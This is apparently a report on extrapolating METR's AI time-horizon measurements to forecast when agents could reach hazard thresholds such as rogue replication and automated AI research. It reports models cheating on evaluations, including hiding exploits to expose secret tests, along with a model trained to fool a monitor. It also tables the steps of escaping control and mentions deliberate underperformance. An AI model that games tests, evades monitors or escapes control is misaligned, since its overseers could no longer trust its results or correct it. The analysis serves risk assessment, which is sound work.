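# Extrapolating AI time-horizon trends to dates for hazardous capability thresholds

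## Time horizons and hazard thresholds

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026). The strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a human expert about a 40-hour work week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

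Several of the harms that most worry AI researchers would take skilled people a long time to bring about: breaking into a well-defended network, keeping an AI system running outside human control, and automating the research that produces the next AI system. Because growth in time horizons has been so regular, forecasters extend the trend to estimate when agents will be able to complete tasks of the length such a harm requires, even if agents can already manage a week of expert work. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what that length is and how closely the test tasks resemble the harm.

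### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon method, which starts with how long tasks take people. The paper uses about 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics processor.

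Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, were timed as they attempted the tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 of these attempts, called human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. They set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks without a baseline, they used their own estimates.

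Next the agent attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study. Each run counts as a success or a failure; where a task has a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at roughly human performance. They then fit a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, to the agent's successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

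Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *p* is the agent's chance of completing it. Fitting the curve gives *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the difference of the logarithms is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80%.

Suppose the fit gives an agent *h* = 4 hours and β = 1. With natural logarithms, the formula reduces to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). The agent's chance of success is 4/8, or 50%, on a four-hour task, 4/5, or 80%, on a one-hour task, and 4/44, or about 9%, on a 40-hour task. Its 50% horizon is therefore four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. The fourfold gap in this invented example is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Which horizon matters more depends on whether a failed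 attempt has harmful consequences for the agent.

### Common misreadings

A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 40 hours, not to how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent can also run for longer than its horizon. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by late 2025 Anthropic was saying its Claude models could work alone for more than 30 hours. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, at 320 minutes.

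A measured time horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within METR's test suite, a horizon averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

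Performance is more uneven outside the suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring model training and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam bases his case against the whole extrapolation on results like these.

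METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to the project. It advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI agents performed as the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, 40 hours of a newcomer's work would take an insider between two and eight hours. This difference matters more for AI research, which is mostly done by insiders, than for intrusion into an unfamiliar network, where the attacker is also a newcomer.

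### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer, evaluator or government says a serious hazard begins or stronger safeguards are due. Many leading developers have committed to measuring specific capabilities and tying their precautions to the results.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026 as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe, or expect, overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI automating research must be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs. Rodriguez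 writes that by the time the threshold is reached, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

Anthropic defined this threshold as a rate of progress, without specifying a task length in hours. Anyone who wants to date it from time horizons therefore has to argue that agents able to do research tasks of a certain length would speed up research by a certain amount. Every forecast of this kind relies on such an argument, and it is usually the weakest part of the forecast.

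Evaluators already use time horizons to help judge hazards. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. This fit the existing trend, which was one of METR's reasons for calling the model a low-risk, incremental step in terms of both automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies and sustains itself outside human control.

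### Why task length might hold back several hazards

Though their content differs widely, these dangers all involve many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. An intruder has to find a way into a network, work out what it contains and extend their access without raising an alarm. An AI system outside human control would have to get money and computers and keep both.

METR thinks of a long task as one in which later steps depend on earlier ones. It explains that a thousand separate one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where every fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

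Small error rates compound over a chain of dependent steps. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes a chain of 100 steps 37% of the time and a chain of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. If the same agent notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the figures rise to 90% and 61%. Success on long tasks therefore depends heavily on noticing and repairing errors.

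Records of failed runs suggest that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only two. o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, compared with eight for GPT-4, though the tasks it failed were harder. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. If that is right, the same growth should bring agents closer to causing any harm that weakness in those abilities currently prevents. This is the best reason to expect that one trend can help predict several hazards.

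The argument fails wherever the obstacle is something other than task length, and there are good candidates for such obstacles. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR on ways its original test tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, and very few punish a mistake. Attacking a defended network differs from the test tasks in all three ways. Defenders are trying to stop the intruder, and one careless move may end the attack. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) added that most months-long human work requires collaboration, while its test tasks are all self-contained. METR also called speculation about the effects of months-long horizons "fraught".

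Poor judgement may be another obstacle, especially in AI research. For the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations that its own researchers could use. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below. Still, an agent could have a horizon of a work year (2,000 hours) on tasks with checkable answers and remain poor at choosing what to investigate. The date when a trend line reaches a hazard's task length is therefore best read as the date when length stops being an obstacle, though others may remain.

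### METR's measurements, 2025 to 2026

METR published the method in March 2025. In the current version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues report that the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The frontier horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Extending this trend, they projected that the horizon would exceed one work month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They also noted that o3 was above the trend line, which may mean that growth had already sped up.

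METR followed with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had human baselines for only five of those 31. The doubling time was still about seven months when measured from 2019, but it was 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, so the choice of starting year had begun to matter a great deal. Some of the apparent acceleration came from the new mix of tasks, which lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

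Agents soon became too capable for this suite as well. The method works only if the suite contains tasks that the agent fails, because otherwise no data constrain the upper part of the curve. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

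METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes far longer tasks and some open-ended ones. It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which implies roughly tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little more than threefold for a doubling time of seven months. Faisal reports that, because of the longer tasks, most of the human times are now estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

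### The steps of a forecast

A forecaster who wants to get from these measurements to the date of a hazard has to do the following, in this order:

1. State the hazard as a task, and estimate how many hours it would take human experts who come to it without inside knowledge.
2. Estimate the time horizon of the best current agents, with its margin of error.
3. Count the doublings between the two lengths and multiply by the doubling time.
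4. Decide which success rate the hazard calls for. The 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by two doublings or more.
5. Choose the curve, that is, decide whether the doubling time will stay as it is, shorten or lengthen.
6. Correct for the real-work gap, the factor by which the horizon on test tasks exceeds the horizon on work that people actually hand to agents.
7. Check the method against events in cyber security and AI research, where some of the projected abilities have already arrived, and combine the remaining uncertainties into a range of dates.

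## Turning a hazard into a task length: autonomous operation

To place a hazard on the time-horizon scale, a forecaster first has to describe it as work that a person could be timed doing. "An AI operating outside human control" is too vague. A usable description might be a copy of the model running for three months on servers it rented with money it obtained itself, while its former operators try to shut it down. This description has a setting and an end point, and it can be divided into jobs.

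For each job, the forecaster asks whether someone else could take over part of it after reading a short brief. If so, the forecaster splits the job and counts each part separately. The hazard's task length is the time a skilled newcomer would need for the longest part that can't be split further, as on METR's scale.

A task length also has to come with a success rate and a setting. An AI that can try again after every failure needs a lower success rate than one whose first mistake alerts the police. The setting covers what the AI starts with and who opposes it. For example, if a human accomplice supplies a funded bank account, the AI can skip much of the work.

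Using only the longest piece tends to make the hazard look closer than it is. If an AI has a 50% chance of completing each of five pieces, it will complete all five only about 3% of the time, unless it can retry the ones that fail. Adding up the hours of all the pieces makes the hazard look further away than it is, and this error can be much larger.

### Why many short jobs do not make a long task

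Besides its thousand one-hour math problems, METR gives the example of searching for needles in a haystack of ten million words. At 250 words a minute, reading it all would take one person 667 hours, or four work months. But a thousand people could do it in 40 minutes each, and the text could be split across a thousand AI calls in the same way, so METR does not count it as a long task.

Work of this kind can still do harm. Suppose an AI raises money by sending 10,000 fraudulent messages, each of which would take a person five minutes to write. That is 833 hours of human labor, or five work months, but the task length is five minutes. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 could already manage four-minute tasks in 2023. Task length hardly limits such fraud today; spam filters, banks' checks and the model's own refusals more likely do. A forecaster who used the 833-hour total as the task length would date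 the hazard years after task length had stopped limiting it.

Calendar time can also be mistaken for task length. Keeping a server running for a year might take an hour of attention a week, or about 50 hours in total, which is far less than a 2,000-hour task. Most of that time would go to short repairs that someone new to the server could make from good logs. Long tasks are more likely in work such as handling a business's dispute with its bank.

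How finely a job can be split also depends on who is doing it. Human organisations complete projects of many work years by documenting work and handing it over. If agents get better at leaving notes for their successors, or at dividing work among copies of themselves, the longest piece of the job gets shorter while the hazard stays the same. A task length estimated for 2025 agents may therefore be too long for 2027 agents.

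### An AI that keeps itself running

Rogue replication is the autonomy hazard that evaluators have worked out most fully. For METR, it includes acquiring and keeping resources and avoiding shutdown. The table lists the parts of rogue replication and marks those for which task length is the likely obstacle.

| Part of the work | Is length the obstacle? | What else stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
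| Copying the model's files out of the developer's systems | Partly | The developer's security and monitoring |
| Obtaining money | Partly | Identity checks, competitors, dealing with people |
| Renting computers | No | Payment and the provider's fraud controls |
| Setting up servers that keep the model running when hardware fails | Yes | Little, once the AI has the machines |
| Keeping everything going for months | Occasionally | Surprises that need a quick response |
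| Avoiding notice | Mostly no | Opponents who adapt, and mistakes that cannot be undone |
| Having the intent | No | The model's training, or the aims of whoever instructs it |

Setting up the servers is the part that best fits the method. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR says it thinks an expert software engineer would need more than 20 hours to get a language model running in a way that survives hardware failures. The task is hypothetical, so 20 hours is an informed guess at the minimum.

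The ability to handle money is harder to express as a task length. In the same report, METR observes that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. Those jobs aren't especially long, but they involve suppliers, customers and guests, and a budget that an early mistake can use up. Witkin quotes METR's admission that few of its original tasks require careful use of a limited resource. An AI living on its own income would face that constraint every day, so its horizon on METR's tasks is weak evidence of how well it would cope.

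Intent cannot be expressed as a task length. If a person deliberately sets an AI loose, the model only needs to follow instructions. Otherwise, the model would have to act against its operators' wishes, and models have already done so on quite short tasks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that models that cheated in METR's evaluations were aware that users did not want this and cheated anyway. The best horizons at the time were around two hours. Cheating on a test is very different from escaping a company, but it shows that models can be willing to break rules before they have long horizons.

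### An AI with its own goals inside an organisation

An agent that a company uses to write code already has computers, credentials and someone to pay its bills, so it can skip most of what the table above lists. It still has to find a harmful action worth taking, carry it out and keep colleagues from noticing, and the length of that task varies enormously. Weakening a security check might take one line of code, while misdirecting a research program for months, through repeated reviews, would be a long task.

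METR ran into this difficulty. It had assessed sabotage by AI models in its work on GPT-5, but left it out of its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. METR explained that it had found it harder to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and that a convincing assessment might need much closer work with the developer. OpenAI did give METR two assurances about the model's access, which no measurement of task length could have provided. It said that it did not rely on the model internally for critical safety or evaluation functions, and that it did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

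Avoiding notice is partly a separate skill. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes experiments in which a model worked on one problem while secretly working on another, and a second AI monitored it. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning did better when the hidden work took more text, which gave them more to catch, or when the model was less likely to succeed at it. Models with longer horizons were better both at evading monitors and at monitoring. A small model of 8 billion parameters learned to fool a monitor based on the much larger GPT-4o after training directly against it, so an AI can acquire this skill without great general ability.

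For this second kind of autonomy, a forecaster can at most estimate when AI systems will be able to carry out particular schemes. There is no reason to think that the shortest dangerous scheme is a long task.

### METR's assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's two 2025 assessments of OpenAI models are the clearest published attempts to infer the risk of autonomous operation from a time horizon. In its August assessment of GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to lead to rogue replication or automated AI research. By "incremental" it meant development with no important change in architecture or in what the model could access, and with a gain in capability no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, two models about four months apart.

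METR acknowledged in November that this definition was flawed because it fixed the amount of progress in advance, when a forecast should estimate that amount. METR said it would in future define the period by inputs such as calendar time or computing power. The assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max therefore covered the next six months of development at OpenAI.

For that period METR wanted a pessimistic, fast-growth projection. It randomly resampled its data many times and used each resample to estimate the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons and the current model's horizon. It moved the starting point back 60 days because OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally before the release. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.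 METR thought most other extrapolations of the same data would stay below 20 hours, and it used that as its upper limit. Confidential information from OpenAI persuaded it that the limit was reasonable.

The projection depends on its starting point, so METR checked whether 2 hours 42 minutes was too low. It had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 48 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks alone raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. With both changes, the estimate was 5 hours 15 minutes and the top of its range was 17.4 hours, which was still under the limit, but not by much.

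METR also tested the model on two software projects that it expected would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game built to a specification. The model and an early version of it made ten attempts in total. None fully succeeded, though one attempt at the stargazing program was a partial success. This is roughly consistent with the model's horizon. With a slope of β = 1, the logistic curve gives an agent with a 2.7-hour horizon a 12% chance of completing a 20-hour task, or about one success in ten attempts.

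METR relied on judgement to get from "under 20 hours" to "low risk". It reasoned that agents at the limit would still fail at least half the time on tasks longer than 20 hours, and that agents usually perform worse in messy real settings than on its tests. An AI trying to replicate would also have to get past fraud teams and law enforcement, which would require much greater reliability on far more complicated operations. METR therefore called rogue replication "very unlikely". It reasoned similarly about automated AI research, which it defined as a more than tenfold speed-up of researchers. It argued that if checking an agent's code takes over a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, a tenfold speed-up is impossible without nearly full automation.

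METR claimed only that a 20-hour horizon, the top of its projection, would be too short for rogue replication. It did not say how long a horizon would be enough. It also qualified the claim because it had not verified OpenAI's assurances, had been making forward projections for only about eight months, and could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power.

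### After the 20-hour limit

Measured horizons passed 20 hours within about a year. METR's projection covered only OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 was well within it at about six hours in December 2025, according to Lee's figures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already at 12 hours in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR published that measurement in May, a month after the date for which its worst case for OpenAI was 13 hours 25 minutes. The ranges are too wide to say that any projection failed, but a limit derived from one company's record offers little reassurance about the industry when another company is ahead.

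The work-week horizon that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 is twice METR's limit of 20 hours, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The human times in the newer set are mostly estimates. If they are too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the horizon is about 17 hours, and at the current doubling time agents would reach 20 hours in less than a month.

METR's 2025 argument therefore no longer holds, because evaluators can't cite short horizons as a reason to think agents are unlikely to replicate. It does not follow that agents are likely to succeed. METR never claimed that agents with a 21-hour horizon could replicate, and most of the obstacles in the table have not shrunk.

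### What risk judgements rest on now

METR had begun to change its approach before the limit fell. In late 2025 it planned to assess whole companies instead of single models, using capability tests, extrapolation, real-world impacts and information requested from the developers. METR's current version, *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, proposes studying a developer's internal incidents for signs of misalignment, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. METR would also examine whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress. Time horizons could inform these assessments, especially the one about agents causing harm, but none of these questions can be answered with a number of hours.

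The measurements had also become less dependable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. Such cheating makes a model's horizon hard to measure and also gives evaluators a more direct reason to worry about alignment.

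Developers' own thresholds also concern a model's effects and whether it can replace human researchers. OpenAI's safety framework sets a "High" capability level for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model was far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Anthropic relied on its August 2026 risk report to assess harm from the model's own misbehavior, and that report rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. A developer could give the same rating to a model with any time horizon if it trusted the model's motives or its own safeguards enough.

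Outside reviews have been limited in depth or scope. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test the capabilities of Opus 5.5. It concentrated on whether the model was accelerating AI research, and did not try to establish whether the model had any particular alignment properties. METR's 11-week study inside Anthropic, which Rodriguez describes, went much deeper but was also about the speed of research.

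The public evidence on autonomous operation is therefore weaker in one respect than it was in 2025. METR's old argument used a published measurement and a stated projection method, so anyone could check whether the limit held. There is no similar trend to extend for a judgement that a model is well aligned, or that monitoring would catch it misbehaving. If that judgement is wrong, outsiders may find out only from an incident.

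### Does any task length correspond to the hazard?

Critics of the whole approach would say that METR's limit was bound to end this way, because no single task length marks the hazard. Witkin argues that METR's benchmark tells us "almost nothing" about whether serious risks will materialize, since its tasks are contrived and its human times come from a small, biased sample. The argument can go further, because even with perfect measurements, the length that matters would depend on circumstances. An AI might need only a few hours of skilled work to become hard to stop if a careless operator has already given it money, servers and broad permissions, but one that starts with nothing and is closely watched might fail even with a horizon of a work year. An AI that is neither inclined nor told to leave won't replicate, however long its horizon.

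All of this counts strongly against treating a horizon as the point where danger begins, but it does much less to weaken a claim about where danger is implausible. If replication requires a piece of work of a certain length, and agents seldom complete work of that length even in tidy tests with no opponents, they are unlikely to complete it while a fraud team is pursuing them. This inference is stronger because test tasks are too easy, so horizons overstate what agents can do. Naam estimates that the overstatement is very large. By his adjusted figure, agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* similarly treats METR's original study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of human-level AI and not much else.

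The lower bound is weaker than it sounds, however. A 50% horizon marks even odds of success, so it leaves no safety margin. On the logistic curve with β = 1, an agent's chance of success falls below 10% only when its horizon is less than a ninth of the task's length, and below 1% only when it is less than a ninety-ninth. If the longest piece of work in replication takes a work month (167 hours), those levels correspond to horizons of about 18.6 hours and 1.7 hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a 19% chance, before any allowance for opponents and messy conditions. If thousands of copies could each make an attempt unnoticed, even a 1% chance per attempt would be too high.

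The lower-bound argument also depends heavily on two further assumptions. First, the tests must not understate what the agent can do, whether because it held back or because the evaluators gave it poor tools. METR took some care over this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and acknowledged that its evidence against deliberate underperformance was weak. Second, the longest piece of the task must really take as long as estimated, but a cleverer plan, a human helper or a better way of dividing the work might shorten it. Sabotage from inside an organisation doesn't meet this second condition to begin with, so the argument gives almost no reassurance there.

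For rogue replication, the argument still has some use at longer task lengths. A forecaster could hold that surviving for months against determined pursuit requires at least one task that takes a month, and estimate when agents will be able to complete tasks of that length. The forecaster may be tempted to pick a new length each time agents pass the old one, but can guard against this by writing down beforehand which task is supposed to take a month and why it couldn't be split into shorter ones.

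## Estimating where current models stand

A forecast starts from the horizon of the best current agents, which Faisal, citing The Information, puts at about a work week. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, that gives a similar figure of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's internal capability index into hours. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because this conversion has to be calibrated on models that METR has already measured. If METR's hours are wrong, Todd's are probably wrong in the same direction.

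Forty hours is a reasonable central figure, but it could easily be off by a factor of two or three. The figure also needs a date, and METR uses the model's release date in its plots. Testing alone takes at least one to two weeks, so a forecaster who counts from the day METR publishes will get dates that are slightly too late.

### Confidence intervals in months

To calculate a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples its own task families, tasks and runs, and refits the curve each time. The interval shows how much the estimate might change if METR had tested the agent on a different set of similar tasks. For a forecast, the width matters mainly as calendar time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is:

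$$\text{width in months} = 3.6 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{upper limit}}{\text{lower limit}}\right)$$

Lee's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 13.2 times the lower one, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or 13 months of growth. If the true horizon was 5 hours instead of the estimated 12, the forecast dates are four and a half months too early, but if it was 66 hours, they are almost nine months too late.

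The table applies the formula to several models. The figures for o3 and Opus 4.5 come from METR, and those for Mythos Preview from Metavert.

| Model and task suite | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Width in doublings | Width in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, January 2026 suite | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 3.5 | 13 |
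| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 suite | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.1 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 suite | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), January 2026 suite | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 10 |

Opus 4.5 appears twice because METR measured it before and after adding long tasks to the suite. The new tasks lowered the upper limit of its interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. A stronger model later tested on the enlarged suite had an interval as wide as Opus 4.5's on the old one. The interval's width depends mostly on how many tasks in the suite are still too hard for the model.

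The faster time horizons grow, the less these errors shift projected dates. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, the interval for Opus 4.6 would have spanned 26 months.

### Why estimates fail near the top of a test

A time-horizon estimate quickly becomes unreliable once an agent fails almost none of the tasks. Suppose the hardest part of a suite is ten tasks of 16 hours each, these tasks alone determine the fit, and the slope β is 1. The horizon is then 16 hours multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures. An agent that completes five of the ten tasks has a horizon of 16 hours, and one that completes six has a horizon of 24 hours. With eight successes the estimate is 64 hours, with nine it is 144 hours, and with ten it has no upper limit. Success on the tenth task therefore changes the estimate from 144 hours to infinity, even though that task might have been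 unusually easy or wrongly scored.

METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called Time Horizon 1.1 nearly saturated soon after its release. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote of this result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. Mythos Preview then reached METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. A forecaster should treat a result like that as a lower bound rather than fit a trend line through it as an ordinary point.

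Faulty tasks also distort estimates more near the top of the suite's range, where a task that nobody could pass looks like evidence of a limit on the model. Such faults are common. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised another 53 when it prepared Time Horizon 1.1, which together made up 40% of the suite. Most of the changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to pass by cheating.

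Estimates for strong models are also more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a statistical fit from settling on extreme values. METR (2026) reported in a note on modelling assumptions that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Strong models were affected most because the penalty has more influence where there are less data. At the current doubling time, a 20% reduction equals about five weeks of growth, which is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.6.

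### The November 2026 tasks and their human times

METR added longer tasks in November to address saturation. Agents fail some of them, so the curve again includes tasks beyond the agents' abilities. Kinniment and colleagues still say in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is that the human baselines have become much weaker.

METR generally gives the people it times the same instructions and tools as the agent, and they work as fast as they can. Where this yields no reliable time, METR uses an expert's estimate, or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. That was a fairly minor compromise when most tasks were short. In Time Horizon 1.1, 29% of tasks lacked a valid measured time, and the problem was worst among tasks of eight hours or more. METR more than doubled the number of these long tasks, but the number with measured times fell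 from six to five.

Cost is much of the reason that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. METR typically collects about four attempts per task. At that rate, 30 tasks of 40 hours each would take 4,800 hours of expert labor if everyone finished, almost twice the total for the original study. Some people would fail or give up, and METR counts only successful attempts toward a task's length.

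In the spring, forecasters knew roughly how long the hard tasks took people, but not how far beyond those tasks the best agents could go. The update shows the agents' limit, but the times people would need for tasks at that limit are now mostly guesses, with few timed attempts to correct them.

METR's human times could be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, since its contractors are new to each project. Naam says a specialist in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster. Witkin objects that METR drew its small sample of people from its own peers. Most of the people in the sample attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and if they are faster than typical professionals, the times are too short.

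The first of these errors matters less to a forecast than it seems, as long as the forecaster measures the hazard in the same units as the horizon. Suppose a network intrusion takes a specialist 20 hours and a skilled newcomer 100. A forecaster who compares a 40-hour horizon with the specialist's time would conclude that agents can already do it more often than not. The right comparison is with the newcomer's 100 hours, and using the specialist's time instead makes the hazard look about eight months closer than it is.

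### Reanalyses of METR's data

Two reanalyses, published in October and November 2026, tested how much the horizon estimates depend on the human completion times. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, which ignores failed attempts, the small number of people behind each average, and the guesswork for tasks that nobody completed. When ErnestScribbler carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation, the confidence intervals widened by only 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that defeats several people is harder than the one successful person's time suggests. That would make forecast dates one to two months earlier.

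The larger risk is still a systematic error in the human times. At ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, forty hours could really be 17 or 92, a shift of about four months either way. Such an error leaves the doubling time alone. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor *c*, then

$$\log_2(cH) = \log_2 c + \log_2 H,$$

which moves the whole trend line up or down without tilting it.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether the logarithm of human time is a good scale of difficulty in the first place. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, let the data decide. Using METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, they replaced the logarithm with a flexible function *f*:

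$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α is the ability of a particular AI, while β and *f* are the same for every AI. In a fuller version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task, allowing for similarities between tasks in the same family. To compare the statistical models, they repeatedly fitted each one to four-fifths of the data and scored its predictions on the rest. The new models predicted success better than METR's approach did.

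The function *f* turned out to be close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is not much harder for an AI, so a small gain in ability lengthens a model's time horizon considerably. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, the horizon grew tenfold between GPT-4 in early 2023 (4 minutes) and o1 in December 2024 (40 minutes), and most of that growth was in the flat range.

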